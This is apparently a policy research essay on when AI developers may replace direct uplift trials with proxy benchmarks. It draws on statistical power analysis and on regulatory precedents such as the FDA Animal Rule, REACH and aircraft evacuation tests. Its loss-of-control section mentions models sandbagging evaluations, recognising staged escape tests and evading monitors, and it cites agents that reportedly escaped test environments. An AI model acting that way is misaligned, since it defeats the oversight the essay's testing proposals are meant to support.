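A small direct test can establish little. The laboratory trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and it would have missed a tripling 27% of the time. By the standard formula, it would have needed roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

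Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to double the odds or have no effect, and a trial of this size then finds no significant difference. That result would occur 64% of the time if the model doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if it had no effect. The regulator should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%, which would hardly justify a different decision. The detailed results, particularly the pooled estimate, are more informative than the absence of significance alone, but they are still consistent with a wide range of effects.

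Direct tests are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Bean and colleagues published in February 2026, about sixteen months after they had finished collecting data. The laboratory trial was published about six months after its last session. Its participants received GPT-5 two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Epoch AI's test has a related problem because it works only while the models don't know the human method. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better, but that is little evidence of whether they could have invented it.

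Users also change. As they become more skilled with models, an old trial will increasingly understate what they can achieve, even with the same model. In the laboratory trial, everyone had four hours of training in using models, and people who used them more were not clearly more successful. That may mean more practice would not have helped, or that the participants needed better instruction. Zhang's results suggest there was room to improve, because on many tests novices would have scored higher by handing in the model's answer.

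METR's attempt to repeat its developer trial shows that a direct test can stop working. The new experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers and covered more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

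METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back certain tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was off limits. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

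The people and tasks that would have benefited most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR believes the true saving is probably larger and says its estimate is likely "a bad proxy" for the real effect. Its possible remedies have drawbacks. Setting the tasks in advance would stop developers from holding any back, but the work would be less like their normal jobs. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would make it even harder to find volunteers.

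Biology trials are less exposed to this for now, because novices work on tasks that the researchers choose. But the trials need a control group that does not use AI. In the laboratory trial, the researchers had to block AI summaries in search engines, and four of the 76 people in the control group still admitted using AI tools occasionally. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. It will become harder to find people who are willing and able to spend eight weeks without AI, and less clear what their results would represent.

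### When a weak direct test tells less than a strong proxy

A test can have both systematic error, as when a benchmark always scores models too high, and random error, as when chance affects who finishes a small trial. Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error, which equals the square of the systematic error plus the variance, a measure of the random error. Direct tests usually have less systematic error than proxies, but they can have far more random error.

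In the laboratory trial, 6.6% of the control group completed the main tasks. If models doubled the odds of completion, about 12.4% of the group with model access would complete them, a difference of about 6 percentage points. In a trial of that size, chance would typically shift the measured difference by almost 5 points. A forecast from benchmark scores that was consistently 3 points off, with hardly any random error, would be closer to the true difference on average than the trial result.

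To know that the forecast is only 3 points off, evaluators must compare earlier forecasts with direct tests, and the gap they find has to hold for new models and new tasks. The evidence so far is not encouraging. In medicine, the size of the gap varied unpredictably from case to case. In software, METR saw signs that the gap between automatic scores and maintainers' decisions was growing, although the trend was weak and no longer significant when METR looked only at the leading models. Zhang's study, taken at face value as a forecast of the laboratory result, would have predicted a 3.4-fold improvement. The best estimate of that result is 1.42-fold, and 3.4 is outside even the wide interval around it.

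A proxy gives stronger evidence when the model fails a necessary subtask. Suppose that 95% of models with a dangerous ability would pass a test and 60% of harmless models would fail it. A regulator who initially put the probability of danger at 50% could lower it to about 8% after seeing the model fail, a much bigger change than the laboratory trial would justify. These figures are invented, and they assume that the evaluators elicited the model's best performance. Leading models also seldom fail such tests in biology now.

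The first premise therefore holds as a general tendency. A direct test deserves more weight than a benchmark when it is large enough, uses a current model and has users who know how to work with that model. A small trial of last year's model with untrained users may deserve less weight than a proxy with a well-established relation to real outcomes, but very few AI proxies have such a relation yet. A direct-first rule should therefore ask the developer to state, before a trial starts, the smallest effect the trial could detect. If the trial would probably miss an effect big enough to change the decision, running it should not satisfy the rule.

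## When a direct test counts as infeasible

The direct-first rule excuses a developer only from tests that it cannot "reasonably" carry out. A developer might say this of a test that nobody could run, one that would break the law, or one whose results would arrive after the planned release date. The third premise, that an outsider can judge whether a direct test is infeasible, is plausible only if the rule specifies which of these obstacles count and how serious they have to be.

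### Grounds for claiming infeasibility

Some tests are technically impossible, such as observing real misuse of a model before its release. Drinking-water regulation has a similar problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency normally limits how much of a contaminant water may contain. For a few contaminants, including the parasite Cryptosporidium, it has no reliable and affordable way to measure whether the concentration is low enough to be safe, so it requires suppliers to follow a set procedure for controlling the contaminant instead.

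Other tests are unlawful or unethical. To learn whether a model would produce sexual images of children, evaluators would have to create illegal material. NIST suggests testing instead whether the model can make explicit videos of adults, which provides partial evidence. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration's Animal Rule makes a similar exception, letting the agency rely on animal studies when researchers cannot ethically test a treatment's effectiveness on people. Some legal obstacles can be removed by getting permission. Security testers, for example, can legally attack a bank's network only with the bank's consent. A developer that cites the law should have to show that it asked for permission, if anyone could have granted it.

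A test may also be too dangerous to run. If novices in a trial made a real pathogen, the trial would create the hazard it was meant to measure and teach dozens of people how to make the pathogen again.

Speed is a problem for almost any study with human participants. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that evaluation could "freeze" if developers had to repeat a full uplift study too often, and that policymakers could end up regulating outdated threats. But whether a test is too slow depends on the date of the decision, which the developer usually chooses.

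Cost is the easiest reason for a developer to give, because nearly every direct test costs more than a benchmark. When physical experiments are expensive, NIST suggests simulating them, for example in a virtual-reality laboratory. Under the direct-first rule, the simulation would itself be a fallback that the developer would have to justify.

A test is statistically hopeless if no realistic number of participants would reveal the effect that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that would be a safety concern. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, the standard formula for the number of people in each group is roughly

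n = 13 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

A study would need nearly 49,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, but only about 28 in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 50%, which is also fivefold.

A developer that calls a trial infeasible should therefore have to state the size of effect the trial would need to detect. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, detecting a doubling with 95% certainty would require about 530 people in each group, while detecting a fivefold increase would require only about 53. That trial had about 76 people in each group, so it was large enough to detect a fivefold increase but not a doubling.

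Finally, some tests require secret knowledge or scarce experts. NIST notes that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, and that developers may lack access to the necessary specialists. A company without virologists can hire some or pay an outside group, but it can't obtain government secrets that way.

### Impossible, impracticable or out of proportion

Most of these obstacles are matters of degree, so the rule also needs a standard for how large an obstacle must be. The strictest standard would excuse developers only from tests that are impossible. A looser one would also excuse them from impracticable tests, which they could not carry out with any means they have or could realistically obtain. The loosest would excuse them from tests whose burden is disproportionate to their benefit, even if they could easily run them. Existing laws differ in how strict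 a standard they set.

US workplace safety law is close to the strict end. It requires the regulator to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible". Cotton companies challenged a limit on cotton dust, which causes lung disease and which the regulator had estimated would cost $656.5 million to control. They argued that the regulator had to show a reasonable relationship between the limit's costs and benefits. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). It held that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that Congress had put workers' health ahead of every other consideration except those that would make protection unachievable. If weighing costs and benefits pointed to a limit of 1,000 micrograms of dust per cubic metre but 500 was feasible, the regulator could not settle for 1,000.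 Extreme costs could still rule out a limit, because Congress wanted goals that industry could achieve economically as well as technically.

OSHRC, the commission that hears workplace safety disputes, used to read "feasible" as requiring it to weigh all relevant costs and benefits, according to its decision in *Sun Ship Inc* (1982). The Supreme Court then ruled out such weighing under a neighbouring part of the law. An AI rule that used the word without defining it would be open to the same dispute.

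The EPA normally has to set numerical limits on emissions of hazardous pollutants. Section 112(h) of the Clean Air Act lets it prescribe equipment or working practices instead if measurement is "not practicable due to technological and economic limitations". It may also do so if a plant cannot channel the pollutant through a chimney or similar outlet, or if another law forbids this. The provision takes account of cost but does not mention weighing it against benefits.

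Section 1412(b)(7)(A) of the Safe Drinking Water Act (*National drinking water regulations* in the U.S. Code) contains a similar exception. The EPA may require a treatment technique instead of a limit on a contaminant if it finds that measuring the contaminant is not economically or technologically feasible. The act defines "feasible" by the best available technology, taking cost into account, and the EPA must check that the technology works in the field as well as in the laboratory.

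In *American Water Works Ass'n v. EPA* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., nevertheless let the EPA read this exception broadly. An environmental group argued that the EPA had to set a limit for lead because suppliers could measure it at reasonable cost. The EPA did not dispute that they could, but argued that "feasible" meant achievable in a way consistent with the act's purpose. Most lead comes from customers' own plumbing, and the aggressive treatment needed to meet a limit could raise the levels of other contaminants. The court accepted this argument, so a measurement that suppliers could perform was legally infeasible. It relied on the doctrine that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a doctrine the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

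English law explicitly weighs risk against burden. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the standard was set in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which arose when part of a mine roadway collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. Lord Justice Asquith explained that a mine owner must compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may omit the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. A precaution therefore remains compulsory even if its burden somewhat outweighs the risk, though Asquith's formula does not specify how large the disproportion must be.

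To see how much the choice of standard matters, suppose a company plans to release a model in eight weeks. A trial with 300 novices in each group would take six months, and the company can afford it. The model scores slightly higher in biology than its predecessor, which gave novices little help in an earlier trial.

| Standard | Would it excuse the company from the trial? |
|---|---|
| "Capable of being done" (US workplace law) | No. Laboratories and volunteers exist, and the company would survive the cost and the delay. |
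| "Not practicable due to technological and economic limitations" (Clean Air Act) | Probably not. The company's release date is neither kind of limitation, though a shortage of laboratories might be. |
| "Feasible" as the EPA read it for lead (Safe Drinking Water Act) | Only if the trial would make people less safe overall, for example by taking scarce virologists away from work on safeguards. |
| "Reasonably practicable" (English law) | Perhaps. The delay counts in the company's favour, but the company must show that the risk is insignificant by comparison. |

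If the new model scored well below its predecessor on every relevant test, the first two answers would stay the same, but the English standard would probably excuse the company. That seems sensible because the trial would be unlikely to change the decision, which is also Anthropic's reason for omitting some uplift trials. A rule that accepted this reason would resemble staged testing, because the results of cheap tests would determine whether developers run a more direct one.

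The English standard is also hard to apply when the precaution is a test, because weighing the risk against the burden requires an estimate of the risk, and the test is the best way to get one. A developer could use a reassuring proxy to argue that the risk is too small to justify checking the proxy. To prevent this, the rule could require the developer to assume the highest risk consistent with its existing evidence. If its benchmarks are consistent with anything from no uplift to a tenfold increase, it should weigh the burden of the test against a tenfold increase. With that addition, "gross disproportion" is probably the best of the four standards for AI, because it allows for trivial cases without excusing a developer for moderate expense or delay.

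### When the test itself is dangerous

Developers can now cite real examples of dangerous tests. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December Reuters report. Testing what agents can do may therefore harm people who never agreed to take part.

These incidents show that containment failed, which is more a reason to improve it before the next test than to fall back on proxy metrics. If a developer could cite its own weak containment, the least careful companies would have the best excuse for avoiding direct tests. A developer that claims a test is too dangerous should have to show that it would be too dangerous even with the best containment anyone could provide, including a government or a specialist laboratory.

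The developer should also compare the danger of testing with the danger of release. A test exposes outside systems to the model for a limited time while evaluators watch, whereas a released model may run for many customers who give it tools and internet access. If an agent is too dangerous to test, a good proxy score usually doesn't justify releasing it. One exception is a test in which evaluators switch off safeguards that the released product would keep, since that test could be more dangerous than the product, at least while the product's safeguards work.

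Stronger containment can make a test less direct. Cutting the connection to the internet protects outside systems, but it also removes the information, targets and defenders that a real attack would involve. Evaluators can restore some of these by building a copy of a company's network inside the closed environment. Under the rule, the developer would then have to run the most direct version of the test that is safe and explain what the containment left out.

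An agent's escape shows that it could defeat that particular containment, but not how often it would succeed, unless the developer also reports how many attempts failed. A developer that cites the escape as a reason for less direct testing should also have to count it as evidence of the agent's abilities when assessing the model.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The target quantity is the chance that a particular model would cause this. A direct test would mean giving the model a real opportunity to escape human control and observing whether it succeeded, but nobody could end the test if it did.

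Biology trials can use a harmless virus, but no safe test can fully reproduce loss of control, because people keep the power to stop the system. A capable model might also realise that a staged chance to escape was not real. Vaccaro and colleagues note that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations to conceal dangerous abilities. If a model behaved well in a staged escape, evaluators would not know whether it would do the same given a real chance or had recognised the test.

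Every developer could therefore show that a direct test is infeasible for what may be the gravest risk. If developers had to do nothing more, the rule would be strict about risks that are easy to test and have no effect on this one. A developer that cannot run the complete test should still have to run the next most direct one. It could test whether a model can get out of a well-built closed environment, copy itself to another computer, obtain money or computing power, or hide its actions from monitoring. As with other subtasks, a model's failure would be more informative than its success, provided it had really tried.

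A developer can also test an easier question. For example, it cannot directly measure whether a model would escape, but it can measure whether its protections would stop a model that tried. Evaluators can instruct the model to evade monitoring inside a closed environment and count how often the monitors catch it. For human misuse, NIST recommends a similar test in which a well-resourced red team pursues a set goal despite the safeguards. Such tests give fairly direct evidence about the protections, although a more capable model might find a method that nobody tried in testing.

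The environmental laws suggest a stronger response. When the EPA cannot feasibly measure a pollutant, the Clean Air Act allows it to prescribe equipment or working practices instead. If it uses the exception in the Safe Drinking Water Act, it must identify treatment techniques that would prevent harm to health as far as feasible. When a developer shows that testing directly for loss of control is infeasible, a direct-first rule could likewise require protections such as restrictions on what the system can access, constant monitoring and a tested means of shutting it down. Developers would have to adopt these protections whatever the proxies showed. If the available protections were not good enough, the model's development could still be delayed, which NIST accepts may be appropriate in such cases.

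The protections would have to go beyond what developers already do. In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the D.C. Circuit considered a rule that required some kilns to burn clean fuels instead of meeting an emission limit. The court pointed out that the requirement would not affect emissions from the ceramics kilns, because they already used such fuels. An AI rule would have the same defect if it required only the monitoring that developers already carry out.

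### Obstacles that depend on who tests and when

A developer can make a test infeasible by starting too late. If it begins planning a six-month trial eight weeks before release, it can truthfully say that it has run out of time. In the kiln case, the EPA justified the fuel requirement by saying that it lacked the data to set a limit. The D.C. Circuit struck the requirement down, holding that missing data did not make measurement impracticable. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot show that a trial was infeasible just by pointing out that it never ran one.

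The rule could judge feasibility as of when the developer should have foreseen the need for the test. NIST advises developers to forecast a model's dangerous abilities before training it, by studying similar models, and to allow enough time in their release plans to manage the risks. A company that did this could recruit participants and book a laboratory during training. It could begin the trial with an earlier version of the model, and offer the finished model to a limited group of users while the trial continued. If the company released a new model every two months, up to three successors could appear before the results of a six-month trial, so the rule might have to require one trial per generation and allow forecasts for the models in between.

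The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Water Works Association v. EPA* (2025), a brief from the business lobby in a dispute over a drinking-water rule, argues that a rule cannot be feasible if the industry as a whole cannot comply within its timeframe. This is a reasonable objection to a deadline set by the government, but it gives little support to a company that chose its own release date, even if competitors make waiting expensive. Under the English standard, the company could count the delay as a sacrifice but would have to weigh that sacrifice against the risk.

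A government can also run some tests that a company cannot, which makes "infeasible" harder to define. NIST points out that US agencies have sensitive information about hostile groups and past incidents, while developers know more about their models. A government laboratory may also be allowed to handle agents that a private one is not. If "infeasible" means infeasible for the developer, the rule would ignore these tests. If it means infeasible for everyone, a company could break the rule just because an agency was too busy to help.

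A fairer rule would require the developer to offer the model to the relevant agency and support the agency's testing. The developer could rely on proxy metrics if the agency declined or missed a deadline. In the lead case, the D.C. Circuit saw a similar problem with holding suppliers responsible for lead from plumbing that their customers owned. AI companies do not control government laboratories, but they can ask them for help. One drawback is that some of the results would be secret, so whoever judged the developer's showing would need clearance to see them.

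Some tests are affordable only for large firms. US water regulation treats water systems differently depending on their size. The EPA gave larger systems less time to comply with its lead rule, partly because they had more technical expertise and served more people. For systems that serve 10,000 people or fewer, the Safe Drinking Water Act requires the EPA to list affordable treatments. If no affordable treatment meets the standard, the EPA may identify a weaker one, but only if it still protects public health.

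These allowances make sense for water because a small system supplies few people. But a small AI company can publish a model for anyone in the world to download, so the harm its model could do depends little on the company's size. Sharing the cost of a test would be better than waiving the test. The laboratory trial covered three companies' models together, though it could not show which model had helped. Testing four models separately, with 300 people using each model and 300 in each control group, would take 2,400 people, or 1,500 if the models shared one control group. A regulator could organise such trials and charge companies according to their revenue.

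A test that is infeasible this year may become feasible next year because a laboratory opens or researchers find a safe substitute for a dangerous agent. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to use numerical limits whenever they are feasible, and the Safe Drinking Water Act requires the agency to review its drinking water regulations at least every six years. Under 42 U.S.C. § 300g-5, a water system that cannot yet comply can receive an exemption with a schedule that normally requires compliance within three years of the original deadline.

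Even with such reviews, a finding of infeasibility can last a long time. In 1991, the EPA chose treatment for lead instead of a limit. In a later lawsuit, the environmental law group Earthjustice argued that the agency's reasons for not setting a limit no longer applied.

A six-year review would be far too slow for AI. An infeasibility showing could expire after one year, or earlier if the developer releases a substantially more capable model. The developer should name the obstacle, explain what would remove it and describe any work it is doing to remove it, so the next reviewer can check for progress. The reviewer should also ask whether the test is becoming harder to run, as METR found when programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. If it is, the developer may have a better chance of running the test now than next year.

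## Who must prove infeasibility: rules of this kind in other fields

Suppose a developer says that no suitable laboratory is free to run a novice trial before its release date, and nobody outside the company knows whether this is true. The **burden of proof** determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer has the burden, it must run the trial or wait, but if the regulator has it, the release goes ahead on proxy evidence and the developer has a reason not to disclose what the laboratories told it. The direct-first rule gives developers the burden because they know much more than regulators about their own schedules, budgets and models.

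The **standard of proof** is how convincing a developer's case for infeasibility must be. If any plausible explanation is enough, writing one will nearly always be cheaper than running a trial. A very high standard will lead some developers to run trials that produce little useful information, because arguing that the trials are infeasible would cost almost as much.

Who judges infeasibility matters because of the judge's interests and the timing of the decision. A regulator who decides before release can hold the product back, but an auditor who reads the file two years later can only order corrections or impose a penalty.

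Regulators of medicines, aircraft, chemicals and air pollution have long made the kind of judgement an outsider would have to make under the third premise, with very uneven results.

### The Animal Rule

Drug makers normally have to prove to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug works in people. Nobody can ethically do this for a smallpox drug, because the disease no longer occurs naturally and a trial would mean infecting volunteers. The Animal Rule, published in the Federal Register (2002), lets the FDA accept animal studies instead.

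A company can use the rule only for products that treat or prevent serious conditions caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. Exposing healthy volunteers to the substance must be unethical because it could kill or permanently disable them, and field trials after an accident or attack must have been infeasible.

Even then, the company can't use the rule if the FDA could approve the product by another route. In 2000, for example, the agency didn't need an animal rule to approve the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for people exposed to anthrax. Volunteers who took the drug had reached blood levels associated with better survival in infected animals, and the drug was already known to work against other human infections. Under the Animal Rule, animal studies alone are therefore the least preferred basis for approval.

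FDA reviewers decide whether a human study would be unethical. One commenter on the draft wanted an ethics board to decide. The agency kept the final decision but said that it or the company could consult such boards in difficult cases, which it expected to be uncommon. Another commenter feared that companies would interpret "lethal" and "permanently disabling" too broadly to avoid feasible human trials. The FDA shared this concern but also worried that narrow definitions would block useful drugs. It said that a lethal substance is one likely to kill at least some of the people exposed to it, and otherwise relied on the good sense of applicants and reviewers.

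Once a company has shown that human studies are out of the question, its animal evidence must meet four conditions:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents or reduces that harm.
2. The product works in more than one species expected to respond as humans would, unless a single species is a sufficiently well-characterised model.
3. The studies measure something clearly related to the desired benefit in people, which is generally survival or the prevention of serious illness.
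4. Data from animals and people allow the company to select an effective human dose.

The condition about mechanism is stricter than the FDA's usual requirements, since a company with successful human trials doesn't have to explain how its drug works. The FDA asks for an explanation here because knowing how the drug works gives a reason to expect that the animal results will apply to people.

The agency also refused to accept repeated studies in one species as a general substitute for studies in a second species. It argued that repetition shows that a finding is credible but not that it is relevant to humans, which was the issue.

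Companies must still test the product's safety in human volunteers. They must also submit a plan for studying the product in use, and carry out the study if an emergency makes it feasible and ethical. The FDA can withdraw approval if the study fails to confirm a benefit or if the company doesn't pursue it diligently. Patients must receive a leaflet explaining that the evidence of effectiveness comes from animals alone.

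FDA's *Animal Rule Information* lists 19 approvals between February 2003 and October 2024. They cover 17 products, because two drugs appear twice in different forms. Only two of the approvals came in the rule's first nine years. This slow start suggests that the conditions were more than a formality, although few companies had suitable products or animal models to begin with.

### One approval, step by step

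In *The development and approval of tecoviromat (TPOXX®), the first antiviral against smallpox*, Merchlinsky, Albright and colleagues describe how tecovirimat met the conditions. They worked for the US government agencies that supported its development.

Researchers first tried what looked like the most direct animal test, infecting monkeys with the smallpox virus itself. Very high doses killed fewer than half the animals. A dose ten times higher killed all of them, but they died of forms of the disease that are rare in people. Trials using the lower doses would have needed extremely large groups, and results from the higher dose might not have applied to typical human cases.

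The researchers switched to monkeypox, a related virus that reliably gave monkeys a severe illness with a rash like that of smallpox. The monkeypox test was less direct in using a different virus but more direct in producing an illness closer to the human one. Nobody could have ranked the two tests from their descriptions alone, so the researchers had to try the smallpox test to discover that it was worse.

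In December 2011, the FDA asked an outside committee whether studies of related viruses could support a smallpox drug. The committee said they could and recommended three models: monkeypox in monkeys, rabbitpox in rabbits and mousepox in mice. The rabbit and mouse models had appeared in scientific journals, but nobody had checked whether they met the FDA's standards. A government agency paid contractors to check them and gave the data to all developers, so each company did not have to repeat the work.

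SIGA, the company developing tecovirimat, chose rabbits as its second species. Every rabbit given a placebo became ill enough to meet the criteria for euthanasia, while nearly every treated rabbit survived. Monkeys had needed more of the drug than rabbits, so the two proxies implied different human doses. The FDA took the cautious option and based the human dose on the monkey results.

SIGA then ran a safety trial in which 359 of 449 volunteers took the drug. The lowest drug levels in their blood were four to eight times those in monkeys given an effective dose. A second committee unanimously supported the drug in May 2018, and the FDA approved it that July, about 16 years after the government began screening compounds.

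For smallpox drugs, proving that human trials were impossible was easier than showing that the animal evidence was good enough, which took most of the work. *FDA Finalizes Smallpox Drug Development Guidance* (Mezher, 2019) covers FDA guidance that directs these drugs as a class to the Animal Rule, so later applicants don't have to argue from the beginning that human trials are impossible.

The same was true of raxibacumab, an antibody against anthrax toxin that the FDA approved in 2012. *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax* (Tsai and Morris, 2015) reports that the drug saved 44% of infected rabbits and 64% of infected monkeys, while all the untreated animals died. But human patients would also receive antibiotics, so the FDA asked whether adding raxibacumab was any better than giving antibiotics alone.

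It was difficult to test whether adding the second drug to an antibiotic helped, because antibiotics given early saved nearly all the animals. Researchers therefore delayed the antibiotics until only 42% of the rabbits were still alive. Among these survivors, 65% of those given only an antibiotic recovered, compared with 82% of those given both drugs. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but an advisory committee voted overwhelmingly that the combination would help patients.

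The reviewers' questions about this and about brain lesions in some animals added two years and more than $10 million to the project. Tsai and Morris concluded that companies should consult the FDA early and often. The case also shows why it helps if the judge can refuse approval, since the company might otherwise have had little reason to answer an expensive question. The committee's vote shows that a strict judge can be flexible about the standard of proof when better evidence is hard to get.

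### When a direct test became possible

Outbreaks of mpox, the disease caused by the monkeypox virus, eventually allowed researchers to test tecovirimat in patients. The FDA had approved the drug only for smallpox. In January 2022, the European Union had authorised it for mpox as well. Like the FDA, it relied mainly on animal studies, but it required annual updates on the evidence.

The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2026) reviews four randomised, placebo-controlled trials, none of which found a significant benefit. In the largest, with 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo, skin lesions took a median of seven days to resolve with the drug and eight with the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another, lesions resolved within 29 days in 69% of treated patients and 70% of those given the placebo. In March 2026, the agency recommended that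 doctors stop using the drug for mpox.

The animal studies could still be right. Patients in the trials started treatment an average of six to nine days after symptoms began, which EMA thinks may have been too late. In monkeys, 83% survived when treatment began four days after infection, 50% when it began after six days, and none without treatment. The animal studies measured survival, whereas the trials mainly measured healing. Deaths were too rare in the Congo trial to show whether the drug prevented any.

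However, late treatment does not fully explain the result. The monkeys that began treatment on day four already had a rash, so their results suggested that the drug would help even after lesions had appeared. The way researchers infected the monkeys may matter more. They injected the virus into a vein, which made the whole body ill almost at once. The agency's expert advisers pointed out that in people the virus multiplies mainly in the moist linings of the body. The proxy differed from human disease in a way that may have changed the result, even though it had met every formal condition.

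Regulators and researchers reached different conclusions about tecovirimat from much the same evidence. The EMA kept its authorisation for smallpox because smallpox takes a different course than mpox and no human data exist. In *Japan approves mpox drug that failed two efficacy trials*, Medical Brief reports that Japan's regulator approved the drug for mpox after the Congo trial had found no benefit. SIGA said the regulator had considered that trial but did not have the results of a second one. The FDA maintains that the drug's failure against mpox does not mean it will fail against smallpox, but Timothy Wilkin, who chaired the second trial, thinks the agency should reconsider its approval.

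The duty to update the evidence did work in Europe, since the concerns arose during an annual review. But the recommendation came about 19 months after the first trial's headline result. If a developer shows that direct tests of an AI model are infeasible and the judge accepts this, the finding could stop being correct long before anyone reviews it.

### Aircraft evacuation: equivalent data instead of infeasibility

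A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner with more than 44 passenger seats in the United States must show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds in simulated emergency conditions. 14 CFR 25.803 requires a full demonstration with real people, in darkness and with no more than half of the exits available, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a combination of analysis and testing will provide equivalent data.

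Evacuation demonstrations are direct tests, but they are dangerous. A 1991 demonstration of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 left a volunteer paralysed. When Airbus tested the A380 in 2006, 873 people got out in 78 seconds, and 33 were injured, including one who broke a leg. Such injuries are a strong reason to use analysis instead where it is good enough. Engineers can combine results from earlier demonstrations, such as how many people per minute pass through a certain type of door, with separate tests of new slides or exits. Analysis works best for a variant of an existing aircraft. The A380 had two full-length passenger decks, and Airbus ran the full demonstration.

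Under the aviation rule, the manufacturer only has to show that the alternative would be as informative as a demonstration, whereas the direct-first rule requires the developer to show that a direct test is infeasible. This limits disputes to engineering, so the FAA doesn't have to argue about budgets and schedules, which manufacturers understand better than it does.

An AI regulator could adopt the same test, but it would have much less evidence for judging equivalence. The FAA can compare an analysis with decades of demonstrations on similar aircraft, whereas an AI regulator would have only the nine dissimilar uplift evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list. Until more evaluations exist, few developers could honestly claim that a proxy provides equivalent data, so a rule based on equivalence alone would in effect require a direct test every time.

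The demonstration is also a proxy for a real accident. Its volunteers are in normal health and know they are in a test, and there is no fire or smoke. An analysis that predicts the demonstration perfectly could still be wrong about a crash. An AI proxy that predicted the results of novice trials would have the same weakness if the trials misrepresented real attackers.

### Chemicals: justifications that few people check

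REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, places the burden of proof on companies on a far larger scale. A company that makes or imports a substance in quantity must register it and submit safety data, and higher volumes require more tests. Annex XI lets the company omit a standard test if the test does not appear scientifically necessary, if it is technically impossible, or if people's exposure to the substance is low enough to make the test unnecessary.

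Testing counts as technically impossible only if the properties of the substance prevent it, for example because the substance is too unstable to test or might explode on contact with water. A company can't claim technical impossibility on the grounds that laboratories are busy or expensive.

The first ground is much broader. It includes "read-across", in which a company infers the toxicity of one substance from tests on a similar one. The company must document why the inference is sound. Inferring a new AI model's uplift from an old model's trial is the same kind of inference.

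The company writes the justification and can normally sell the substance before anyone has examined it. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) originally had to check at least 5% of the files in each volume band, and the EU raised that minimum to 20% in 2020. ECHA has repeatedly found poor justifications, particularly for read-across. A common fault is to point out that two substances have similar structures without providing evidence that they have similar effects on the body.

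The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) reviewed files for chemicals that companies make or import in quantities above 1,000 tonnes a year. It reported in 2018 that about a third of the files did not meet the law's data requirements. In an earlier round, the BfR had labelled many entries "complex" because the company had departed from the standard test and a screening could not settle whether its reasons were good enough. The third premise therefore needs caution, since even specialists with the file often could not judge a justification quickly. A chemical with a missing test or a badly justified departure from one may still be safe, but nobody has shown this in the way the law requires.

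Simple arithmetic shows why rare checks produce weak justifications. Suppose a test costs €5 million and an unsound justification costs €0.2 million to write. If a reviewer catches the company, it must run the test after all and also loses D million euros through fines and delay. Where a is the chance of being caught, the unsound justification is cheaper on average if

0.2 + a(5 + D) < 5.

If reviewers check 5% of files and catch every unsound justification among them, cheating is cheaper unless D is at least €91 million. If they check 20%, D needs to be only €19 million. If they check every file before the product goes on sale, cheating never pays, even without a fine. The costs are invented, and many companies would be honest anyway, but the calculation shows how much a regulator gains by checking every file in advance.

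REACH is an imperfect precedent because it discourages some of the tests that its standard list requires. Companies may test on vertebrate animals only as a last resort, so the law encourages them to find acceptable substitutes. The direct-first rule has no similar reason to encourage substitutes, except when the direct test is dangerous or harms its participants. REACH's animal tests are also themselves proxies for harm to people.

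### Kilns: when the regulator has the burden

In the kiln case, *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2007), the EPA had to show that an emission limit was infeasible before it could require clean fuels instead, and the court did not accept missing data as a reason. But in 1994 the same court had sided with the agency in a case about lead in drinking water.

The wording of the two laws helps explain the difference. In the lead case, the agency could argue about what "feasible" meant. The Clean Air Act lists specific grounds, so judges who were not engineers could see that the agency's reason was not among them. They did not have to decide whether measuring the emissions would have been difficult.

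The result was less satisfactory for public health, because the kilns had no national limits of this kind for about eight years. The court threw out all the standards for brick and ceramics kilns because the regulator's justification had failed, and the agency did not issue new ones until 2015. An AI rule should specify what happens when a judge rejects a developer's showing, and the public should not end up less protected than before. For a new model, the rule could require the developer to keep it unreleased, or to release it only with the protections it would need if the direct test had gone badly.

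### What made the showings reliable

The most careful showings came under the Animal Rule, and many of the worst came under REACH. Several differences could explain this. The FDA decides before a product goes on sale, talks to companies while they are still designing their studies, and can send inspectors to the laboratories. Between 2009 and 2018, it held ten advisory committee meetings on products of this kind. ECHA receives far more files than it can read closely and usually sees them after the company has finished its work.

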